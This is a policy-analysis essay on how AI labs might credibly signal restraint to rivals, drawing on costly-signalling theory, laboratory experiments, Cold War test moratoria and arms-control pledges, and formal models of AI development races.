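Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal costly. A leader ties their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold them to. A leader sinks costs by bearing the cost at the start, as when a government mobilises troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either method. He also suggested that tying hands carries a greater risk of war, since a leader who has staked their reputation on standing firm finds it hard to back down.

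A lab that publishes a promise to stop at a capability threshold ties its hands, while one that pauses and leaves its chips idle sinks costs. An honest lab should prefer the promise, because it expects to keep its word and never face a penalty for breaking it. But Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that signals that penalize only a sender who breaks its word are much easier to find for threats than for reassurance. Voters tend to punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they are less likely to punish one who abandons a concession to an adversary, and a hawkish public may welcome it.

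An AI company has a similar difficulty. If it promises to stop and then continues, its investors may be relieved. The promise binds only if someone who matters to the company would object to its being broken, such as safety staff, a regulator or customers who chose the company for its caution. Without such people, a lab that wants to reassure its rivals usually has to give up something valuable, which makes even honest labs reluctant to try. If honest labs then limit themselves to small gestures, a lab that is only pretending to hold back can easily make the same gestures.

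### Kydd's model of reassurance

Two rivals who are both willing to hold back may still race because neither trusts the other. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy players can escape this by reassuring each other, if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks to reach mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents a version of the model with specific payoffs. A benign player has stag hunt preferences and likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile player has prisoner's dilemma preferences and would rather exploit the other player.

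| | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −1 | −1 |

The players meet twice and move simultaneously each time. Payoffs in the first meeting are those of the second multiplied by α, so α measures how much is at stake in the first meeting compared with the second. Each player knows its own type and thinks the other is benign with probability t, which Kydd calls trust.

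Suppose that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect. Two players who have both cooperated do so again in the second round, and otherwise both defect. A benign player then expects t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α from cooperating at first and tα from defecting. A hostile player expects 2tα from defecting at first. If it pretends to be benign, it expects t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α, because it can exploit a benign partner in the second round. Comparing these amounts shows that the first step separates the two types when

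2t ≤ α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

if t is below one half. If t is one half or more, only the lower limit applies.

The first step must matter enough that a hostile player would rather exploit it at once than wait for the bigger prize. It must also be small enough that a benign player will risk being exploited. If each player gives the other a one-in-three chance of being benign, the first step has to be worth between two thirds and twice as much as the later one. Kydd's result is hopeful in that a suitable first step exists at any level of trust above zero, but the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. Two labs that each give the other a one-in-ten chance of being benign would need a first step worth between 20 and 25 percent of the later one, and they would probably struggle to measure the stakes that finely.

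Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. The computer paired them at random for each game, assigned each player a benign or hostile type, and told them the odds that their partner was benign. The first round's stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second round's to twice the second round's. After the first round, players could win 50 cents by correctly guessing their partner's type.

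Cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the first-round stakes were higher, as Kydd's theory predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when those stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Benign pairs also did best with stakes in the middle. But Yoder and Haynes found far less cooperation than the model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, benign pairs cooperated in the second round at most a little over 40 percent of the time. Even with high trust and the best stakes, they did so 54 percent of the time, while the model predicts 100 percent.

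Some players lost money by being too suspicious. Benign players defected in 43 percent of the first-round moves where they should have cooperated. After seeing a partner cooperate, these defectors raised their trust less than players who had cooperated. They also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for cooperators. Executives may reason more carefully than students, but they also have more to lose by trusting the wrong rival.

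### How goodwill can look like weakness

Suppose the earlier example includes a third lab, which is running out of money and chips, so a six-week delay costs it only 1. It wants to seem cautious, so it delays too. A rival that sees the delay can still rule out the lab that cares only about its lead, but it can't tell whether it is facing a cautious lab or a weak one. If the rival thinks the leader is cautious, it may feel safe to slow down, but if it thinks the leader is struggling, it may see a chance to overtake it.

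States have long had the same trouble, which Yoder traces to two conflicting aims. A state that wants to reassure a rival tries to show that their goals are compatible. A state bargaining over something in dispute tries to look as if it cares a great deal about it and would fight for it. A concession helps with the first aim but undermines the second. AI companies often pursue both at once, as when a lab asks its competitors to slow down while competing with them for the same customers and chips.

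Half-measures can be worse than either full restraint or none. Fearon argued that a limited show of resolve reveals weakness, since a determined state would have made the largest one it could. A short pause may do similar damage, because it suggests to rivals that the lab is in difficulty, while the lab gives up too little to prove that it means well.

A lab's position in the race also affects how rivals interpret its restraint. Yoder observes that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong. In the early 2000s, American observers could learn little from China's cooperative behaviour, because a China with hostile aims would have behaved the same way until it had more power. By the same reasoning, a lab in third place that calls for everyone to slow down gives little evidence of what it would do in first place. Restraint by the leader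 is better evidence, because the leader could lose its position by slowing down.

A lab that pauses could try to prove its strength separately by showing that it has the money and chips to restart at once, which a struggling lab could not do. But rivals would then worry that it will restart, which makes the pause less reassuring. Slowing down to reassure one competitor also leaves the lab exposed to all the others, just as a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour is left exposed to the rest.

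### Osgood's plan of small announced steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way round this conflict in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps, invites the other to respond in kind, and carries out each step on schedule whether or not it gets a response. The steps should be easy to verify. If the other side reciprocates, later steps can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first side responds firmly enough to undo the gain and then goes back to the plan.

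Osgood tried to answer the charge of weakness by insisting that no step should impair a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Announcing the whole series of steps in advance also helps, because a government that has published a timetable is less likely to look like it is giving in to pressure. A lab could adapt the plan by announcing a two-week delay to one training run, then a longer delay, while keeping the staff and chips it would need to catch up if its competitors sped up.

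Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that concessions calm an opponent that is acting out of fear but encourage one that wants to expand, which will then expect more of them. The side making the concessions often does not know which kind of opponent it faces, though Osgood's small steps limit what it can lose while finding out.

But small steps are also poor evidence, because they cost little. Either lab in the earlier example would make a two-week delay. Three such delays cost as much as one six-week delay, so together they can still convince rivals who suspend judgement until the third is over. Kydd's model suggests that one step of the right size would be as convincing as the whole series. The Purdue students, however, stayed doubtful even after a costly step, and people like them may need to see several.

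In 1978, Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory experiments on Osgood's plan and found broad support for it, particularly for announcing cooperative moves and then making them. The Cold War record, including Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, is a harder test of the plan because governments have more at stake than students playing for small sums.

### Four kinds of cost in AI restraint

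In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, extended Fearon's two methods to four by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies the four methods to AI policy. The last column of the table below matches each method to a form of restraint by an AI lab.

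| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What the payment depends on | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A promise to stop at a capability threshold |
| Sunk costs | At once | Nothing | A pause that leaves chips idle |
| Instalment costs | Over time | Nothing | A withheld release |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A delay spent building safety tools |

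A company that promises to stop at a threshold gives up nothing until a model reaches it. If the company then carries on, it loses its reputation. But if it runs its own tests and can rewrite its promise, it may be able to continue without visibly breaking its word.

Leaving chips idle is the closest thing to a pure sunk cost, because the company can never recover the lost weeks of computing. The loss is smaller if the company stops training but uses the chips for something else, such as serving more customers, which brings in revenue.

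A company that withholds a finished model loses sales each month. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its skill at cyber-attacks. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. On the day of such an announcement, the company has lost almost nothing, so rivals have to judge how many months of lost sales it will accept. Quek makes the same point about a foreign military base, whose upkeep signals commitment only as long as others expect the government to keep paying for it. A company could make its promise firmer by also tying its hands, for example by naming the conditions for release in a contract.

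Reducible costs, the least familiar kind, are partly recovered if the party that bears them does what it said it would. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel from its naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. The evacuation was a modest expense that would have reduced American losses in a war, so it made the American threat to fight more credible. CSET's example in AI is investment in models whose workings people can interpret. A lab that delays a training run to build interpretability tools recovers some of the money if it keeps its safety promises, because it needs the tools to do so, while a lab that plans to ignore its safety thresholds has less use for the tools. The weakness of the example is that these tools can also help a company build better products, in which case a careless lab would recover the cost too.

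### Whether receivers value cost as senders expect

A sender that accepts a cost in order to be believed assumes that the receiver will reason about cost as the theory describes. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this with three controlled experiments on threats. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. Receivers, however, were as likely to give way to a threat without a sunk cost as to one with it, which Quek calls a gap between sender and receiver. Threats without a sunk cost worked on 51 percent of receivers in an online experiment and 56 percent in a laboratory at MIT.

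The sunk cost in those games was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, so Quek varied the amount in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. He recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017 and told them that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10, and each participant read about only one of the four kinds of cost. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

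| Average rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a low cost was no better than none. Ratings fell slightly, though by too little to rule out chance. High sunk costs raised the rating by 0.85 points and high tied-hands costs by 0.46, while the rise of 0.35 for high instalment costs was not statistically significant. Reducible costs raised the rating by 0.93 points when low and 1.84 when high. If AI executives judged pauses in this way, a token delay would gain a lab nothing, and a withheld release would persuade less than an equally expensive pause.

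The four ratings in the zero-cost column should be about equal, since none of those threats cost anything. They differ by as much as 1.34 points, which suggests that the wording of the scenarios also influenced participants. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows. Participants were judging threats, and they may not judge concessions the same way.

*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public, found that people believed a foreign state was hostile when it mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see the move as conciliatory when it withdrew even a large part. This suggests that a lab may have to give up much more to reassure a distrustful competitor than it would need to spend to alarm it.

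Receivers can also trust a signal too much. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had senders make promises that took different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked the recipients directly, they did not say that promises that took more effort were more reliable, so they were acting on something other than a belief about the sender. Effort seems to win trust even when it is as easy for a pretender as for an honest person, and so fails Spence's condition.

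De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let people communicate through free messages, by burning money, or both, and found that senders preferred free messages. Senders with the most favourable information began to burn money only when their interests diverged further from the receiver's and free messages stopped working. Competing AI labs have sharply divergent interests, so this is roughly the situation in which one would expect statements of good intent to fail.

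Politicians seem more attentive to cost than the receivers in Quek's first experiments were. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both of Fearon's methods changed their assessments of another country's resolve. How credible they found a signal depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. The heads of rival labs also differ in outlook, so a pause expensive enough to convince one may not convince another.

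## What states did when a rival disarmed or stopped testing first

Governments have several times given up a weapon or a kind of test before their rivals did, with far more at stake than students have in a laboratory experiment. For the older cases, historians can also read what officials wrote in private, which sometimes shows whether a state was responding to its rival's restraint or doing what it had already planned.

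### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other two to do the same. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) uses American government papers to reconstruct what followed. The Soviet Union gave up almost nothing at first, because it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one.

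American officials disagreed about how a longer halt to testing would affect the United States. The Pentagon warned that it would end promising weapons research, while James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it would preserve the American lead. Most of the government's scientists expected to be able to check compliance. They believed seismographs could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, roughly a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb, with few if any inspections on the ground.

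President Eisenhower thought the Soviet offer was propaganda and told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that its timing seemed peculiar. But his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviets would face little pressure to accept American proposals as long as the United States insisted on testing. Eisenhower agreed to suspend American tests from 31 October. He had already enlarged that summer's test series to collect more data before any halt. Both sides then hurried through further tests, including 17 by the Soviet Union in September and October. The Soviets tested twice more in the first days of November, which Eisenhower overlooked, and then neither side openly tested for almost three years.

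The moratorium began to weaken within weeks. In January 1959, results from the last American tests suggested that seismographs could reliably detect only underground explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. The United States wanted more inspections than the Soviets would allow, and by February a senior State Department official said that American tactics were mainly meant to avoid blame if the talks failed. In April 1961 US intelligence still thought secret Soviet tests unlikely, because exposure would be so embarrassing for Moscow, but fear of them kept growing in Washington. After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks while making the Soviets look responsible.

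The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. The United States followed on 15 September. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told weapons scientists of the decision on 10 July. Analysts at the CIA (1961) thought the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) adds technical motives, the most urgent being missile defence. In late July the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had recommended preparing to test again, so the moratorium might not have lasted much longer even if the Soviets had kept to it.

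### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop and stockpile biological weapons. By then it had a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway in Utah. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe the programme's capabilities as advanced. Still, giving it up reduced American military strength only modestly. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, and many of its officers doubted the value of weapons whose effects depended on the weather.

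Outsiders could not easily check that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Nixon kept research on defence against biological attack, which can involve growing the same microbes as weapons work. The government destroyed its stockpile and gave part of Fort Detrick to cancer researchers, but this could not prove that it had no secret laboratory elsewhere. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons for all its members but did not provide for inspections.

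Historians know little about how Soviet leaders interpreted Nixon's decision. Most of what they know about the Soviet programme comes from former staff of its civilian branch, Biopreparat, who were not cleared to know about decisions at the top, as a National Defense University paper explains. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote that he believed the Americans were still making biological weapons until he toured their old sites in December 1991.

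American intelligence had encouraged that belief. In 2000, the historian Raymond Garthoff described how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general secretly working for the United States, passed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing. It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders acted on these reports. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention them, but the main decisions had been made more than ten years before 1986.

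The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme to 40 to 50 facilities. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of them in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviets had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so Nixon's decision did not prompt them to begin. In the early 1970s Soviet biologists also gave the leadership a separate reason to expand by urging it to exploit the new genetic methods that worried Paul Berg and his colleagues. American restraint may have made a secret programme more attractive by leaving the Soviets without a competitor, but no known document confirms this.

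### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. American officials replied that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause. Their explanation became less plausible as Gorbachev kept extending the halt while the Americans went on testing. In August 1986 the FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noticed that he was making unusual efforts to justify the policy to his own public and suggested that he might be under pressure at home to resume testing.

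The Americans could have used seismographs to check fairly well, though not perfectly, whether the Soviets had stopped testing. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States stopped testing too. According to Time magazine, the Reagan administration had dismissed the Soviet moratorium as a propaganda ploy but began to listen after this offer. In the summer of 1986 Soviet scientists let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismographs near the main Soviet test site.

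The administration still refused to join. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported a State Department spokesman's statement that a moratorium was not in American or allied security interests. The government wanted to keep testing new and existing warheads, so it had reason to refuse even if Gorbachev was sincere. It also distrusted him. FBIS analysts thought he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* repeats Reagan's charge from December 1985 that the Soviets had broken a series of arms agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which they had in fact violated.

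The United States held more than 20 tests during the Soviet moratorium. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding most tests for a year, but dropped the measure that autumn before a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987, and it did so on 26 February.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls these steps unilateral-reciprocal because Bush promised to act on his own but challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. The plan resembled the announced steps Osgood had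 recommended, except that Bush began with a very large one.

The United States gave up less in its 1991 nuclear cuts than their size suggests. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, and many of the short-range weapons in Europe would have landed on countries that were no longer enemies. Satellites could show that bombers had left their alert positions, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could inspect the other's destruction of warheads.

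Bush telephoned Gorbachev before the announcement. Koch writes that Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and let Bush tell the public that he was optimistic about the Soviet response. Eight days after the announcement, Gorbachev promised similar cuts in short-range weapons, a limit of 5,000 long-range warheads instead of the 6,000 in a treaty signed that July, and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert, but US analysts pointed out that the Soviets had already deactivated some of these, according to The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced further cuts. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced his own the next day, so he had probably prepared them before Bush spoke.

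Bush's example was probably not the only reason for the Soviet cuts. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, so it is debatable which of them moved first. A failed coup in Moscow that August had also made both governments worry about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up, which gave each a reason to collect and destroy the weapons whatever the other did. Bush's public challenge still probably affected the timing and made it easier for Gorbachev to act.

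Gorbachev's halt to testing, unlike his earlier one, also influenced US policy. In 1992 the US Congress voted for a temporary moratorium, and the United States stopped testing that September. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the case for designing new warheads was weaker.

### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests in 2022

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). The United States gave up little by doing so. It had already destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, and it remained free to keep such missiles and to test them without hitting anything. It also operates more satellites than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris. Compliance is easy to check because radars around the world can track the fragments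 of a destroyed satellite.

Only China, India, Russia and the United States have destroyed satellites in this way. The first countries to follow the American example were Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea (Arms Control Association, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). None of them had shown that it could carry out such a test, so they gave up very little. By October 2023, 37 countries, 27 of them European Union members, had made the promise, according to the Secure World Foundation (2024). China, India and Russia had not.

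In December 2022, the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on countries to pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Ten months later, most of the countries that voted in favour had still not made the pledge themselves. A South Korean diplomat told a conference in June 2023 that these countries needed time to review its domestic effects, SpaceNews reported.

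The archives on this case are closed, so outsiders have to rely on Russian and Chinese officials' public statements. The officials objected that the pledge did nothing about existing weapons and came from a country that had already done its own tests. They wanted a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States had opposed without offering an alternative. That had often put American diplomats on the defensive at the UN, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, which gave Washington a diplomatic motive for the pledge as well as a practical one. Some of the countries that joined may have been reacting mostly to Russia's test of November 2021. That test produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter, according to Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing*.

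### What went with reciprocation

Fearon's and Kydd's models suggest that a state can persuade its rivals by making a sacrifice. If so, states should have reciprocated more often when the rival's first step required a large sacrifice and was easy to verify. They might also have reciprocated more often when relations had recently improved.

| First step | Cost to the first mover | Ease of checking | Relations beforehand | What the rival did |
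|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Low at first | Good, or so officials thought | Mixed | Joined after seven months |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Poor | Improving | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Moderate and rising | Fairly good | Poor | Continued testing |
| US nuclear initiative, 1991 | Fairly low | Poor for warheads | Very good | Announced similar cuts after eight days |
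| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low | Very good | Very poor | China, India and Russia had not joined by October 2023 |

How much a state gave up correctly predicts the response in only two of the five cases, 1969 and 2022, when the state gave up little and its main rivals did not respond. Gorbachev's 18 months without tests was the largest sacrifice and also failed, while the smaller ones of 1958 and 1991 succeeded. Ease of checking also predicts the response in only two cases, 1958 and 1969. It may matter more for whether restraint lasts, since the first moratorium weakened when American officials lost confidence in their seismographs, and the largest known deception concerned the weapons that were hardest to inspect.

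The state of relations beforehand fits these cases best. The United States and the Soviet Union were on very good terms in 1991 and on poor terms in 1985, and the American pledge of 2022 came two months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The clear exception is 1969, when talks on limiting nuclear arms had just begun. The 1958 case fits if the modest thaw after Stalin's death counts as good relations, which is doubtful so soon after the Soviet invasion of Hungary. Good relations can also result from earlier concessions. By 1991 Gorbachev had withdrawn his army from Afghanistan and announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Europe, and Bush's officials may have trusted him partly for that reason.

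Whether a state reciprocated is also imperfect evidence of whether it believed its rival. Eisenhower did not trust the Soviet offer but joined the moratorium because he cared about world opinion. Reagan's government might have continued testing in 1985 even if it had fully believed the Soviet government.

Five cases can't settle much. A factor unrelated to the outcome, with a 50 percent chance of fitting each case, would still fit at least four of the five 19 percent of the time. With three such factors, the chance that at least one would do so is 46 percent. These cases are also well known partly because they ended in striking successes or failures, and less dramatic ones might look different. The cases aren't independent, either. Four involve the same two countries, and in 1985 American officials still remembered how abruptly the Soviets had resumed testing in 1961.

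### How leaders and intelligence services judge a rival's intentions

Even a visible step that involves real sacrifice may fail to persuade observers who are paying attention to something else. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* examines how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. An article from the same research, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), draws on more than 30,000 archival documents to compare three explanations of how officials judge an adversary. The first is that they go by actions that involve a sacrifice, such as leaving a foreign war, and the second is that they go by the size of its armed forces. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own, is that political leaders favour vivid evidence that fits their existing beliefs, especially impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence services rely on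 what they know best, which is usually weapons.

The Reagan administration is a good test because its members watched the same Soviet actions and drew different conclusions. In 1986 Reagan still distrusted Soviet aims. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to change their minds in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted an American proposal on medium-range missiles. In 1988 the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections convinced them. Signalling theory predicts that actions requiring sacrifice, like these, will persuade a rival. But Reagan also gave great weight to his four summits with Gorbachev, whom he came to regard as a friend. He was also impressed when the Soviets began to let people leave the country whose names he had privately given Gorbachev, although this required little sacrifice.

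Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until late 1987, never changed his mind about Soviet intentions. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviets had given up their long-term aggressive designs. He had started with more hawkish views than Shultz and had met Soviet leaders less often, and either could explain the difference between the two men.

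The intelligence services also took until mid-1989 to revise their view of Soviet aims, about a year longer than Reagan. Until then, their joint estimates described Gorbachev's arms proposals as propaganda or as a way to gain time for the Soviet economy. The services looked mainly at Soviet weapons, which Moscow was still modernising.

Personal impressions can also be badly wrong. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain returned from meeting Hitler in September 1938 convinced that he could rely on Hitler's word. Some of his ministers gave more weight to Hitler's record of broken promises. Yarhi-Milo does not judge which kind of evidence is more accurate. All three cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, whose archives are less complete.

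Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, find a similar pattern among ordinary Americans. In two survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the people most willing to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so a costly signal pushed opinions further apart. If executives and officials react the same way, an AI lab's pause may mostly convince people who already trusted the lab.

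### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

AI companies face some of the same temptations as the governments of 1958. A lab can announce a pause just after finishing a large training run, when it loses least by stopping. If several labs agreed on a date to stop, they might rush to finish training runs first, as both superpowers did with their tests. New evidence could also undermine an agreement, for example by showing that a test for dangerous abilities misses more than its designers thought.

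McDonnell concludes from three Cold War cases, including the 1958 moratorium, that great powers cooperate on nuclear risks more easily when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, both take a long view, and cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions are weak among AI labs, which compete for the same customers, often plan around the next model or round of funding, and do most of their work in private.

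The problem gets harder as the number of participants grows. McDonnell advises diplomats to keep the number of countries small, and the main nuclear cases involved two. Five labs form ten pairs, and each pair may have its own reasons for distrust. A newcomer can also upset an arrangement among the leaders, as France threatened to do when it exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960, during the moratorium. The anti-satellite pledge has a likely parallel in AI, since labs that can't build a frontier model could promise restraint long before their stronger competitors do.

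An AI developer that pauses may lose revenue within weeks, and some of its customers may never return, whereas nuclear tests had no paying customers. Rivals can estimate the lost revenue more easily than the military value of a cancelled test, but the developer's investors will press it to resume. Weapons laboratories also lobbied for more testing, but their governments could keep funding them during a pause.

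AI development also moves faster than nuclear testing did. The superpowers took seven months to turn the Soviet offer of 1958 into a moratorium, which then lasted almost three years. When it collapsed, the United States needed two weeks to resume testing, and McDonnell cites historians who found that these hurried tests produced little useful science. A lab that keeps its chips and staff ready could restart a training run much sooner and benefit from it immediately, and its rivals would have less time to find out and respond.

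The analogy is also weak on inspection. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and a destroyed satellite leaves debris, but a training run is much harder to detect from outside. Biological weapons are probably the closest match, because harmless and forbidden work can take place in similar laboratories. Inspectors may also learn things that the inspected side wants to keep secret. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, and Khrushchev rejected the idea within hours. The Soviets would have given up more than they gained, because the Americans already published so much about their bases. A leading AI lab could object to inspection by its competitors for the same reason.

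Companies have less control over their people than the Soviet Union had. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, stayed hidden from most of the world until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. An AI researcher who learns that a supposedly paused run is continuing can resign and join a competitor. Companies also answer to governments, while the superpowers answered to no higher authority. A government could order every lab in its territory to stop and send inspectors to check, but it would have no such authority over labs abroad.

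## When rivals use the pause to catch up

A lab that is free to continue may respond to a competitor's pause even if it learns nothing new about how dangerous the technology is or what the competitor intends. The pause changes the lab's chance of finishing first, and therefore what it gains by skipping safety tests.

### How one pause can tempt a rival and another can calm it

Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to a trailing lab, and skipping its safety tests carries an expected accident loss of 20. The lab has no chance of winning if it runs the tests. While the leader keeps going, skipping them gives the lab a 10 percent chance, which is worth 10. That is less than the expected loss, so the lab runs the tests. If the leader pauses, skipping them gives the lab a 35 percent chance, which is worth 35, so it skips them.

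Suppose a lab is narrowly ahead and would lose 100 if its rival overtook it. Skipping its tests carries an expected loss of 20. If the rival has not paused, stopping to test gives the lab a 40 percent chance of being overtaken, an expected loss of 40, so it skips the tests. If the rival has paused, the chance falls to 5 percent and the expected loss to 5, so the lab tests.

| | Value of skipping tests while the other lab runs | Value of skipping tests if the other lab pauses | Cost of skipping | Response to the pause |
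|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing lab | 10 | 35 | 20 | Starts skipping tests |
| Lab narrowly ahead | 40 | 5 | 20 | Starts running tests |

When a rival shows restraint, a trailing lab becomes less careful because it hopes to win, while a lab narrowly ahead becomes more careful because it has less fear of losing. Restraint is therefore a strategic substitute for the trailing lab and a strategic complement for the leader. Each lab weighs the downside of a shortcut against how much it improves its position, so a rival's pause changes its choice only if it tips that balance. If the penalty for skipping tests were 50, both labs would test regardless of what the other did, and if it were 3, both would skip.

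A pause by the leading lab gives its rivals the strongest evidence of danger, but it also tempts them most, because it gives them a new chance to catch up. A pause by the second-place lab gives the leader less information and puts the leader under less pressure. With three or more labs, the leader's pause gives the second-place lab new hope of catching up, but that lab still fears the labs behind it.

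### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

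In the model, a team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. The number e, called enmity, ranges from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

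s = μ / (en)

if μ is less than en, and otherwise every team chooses complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

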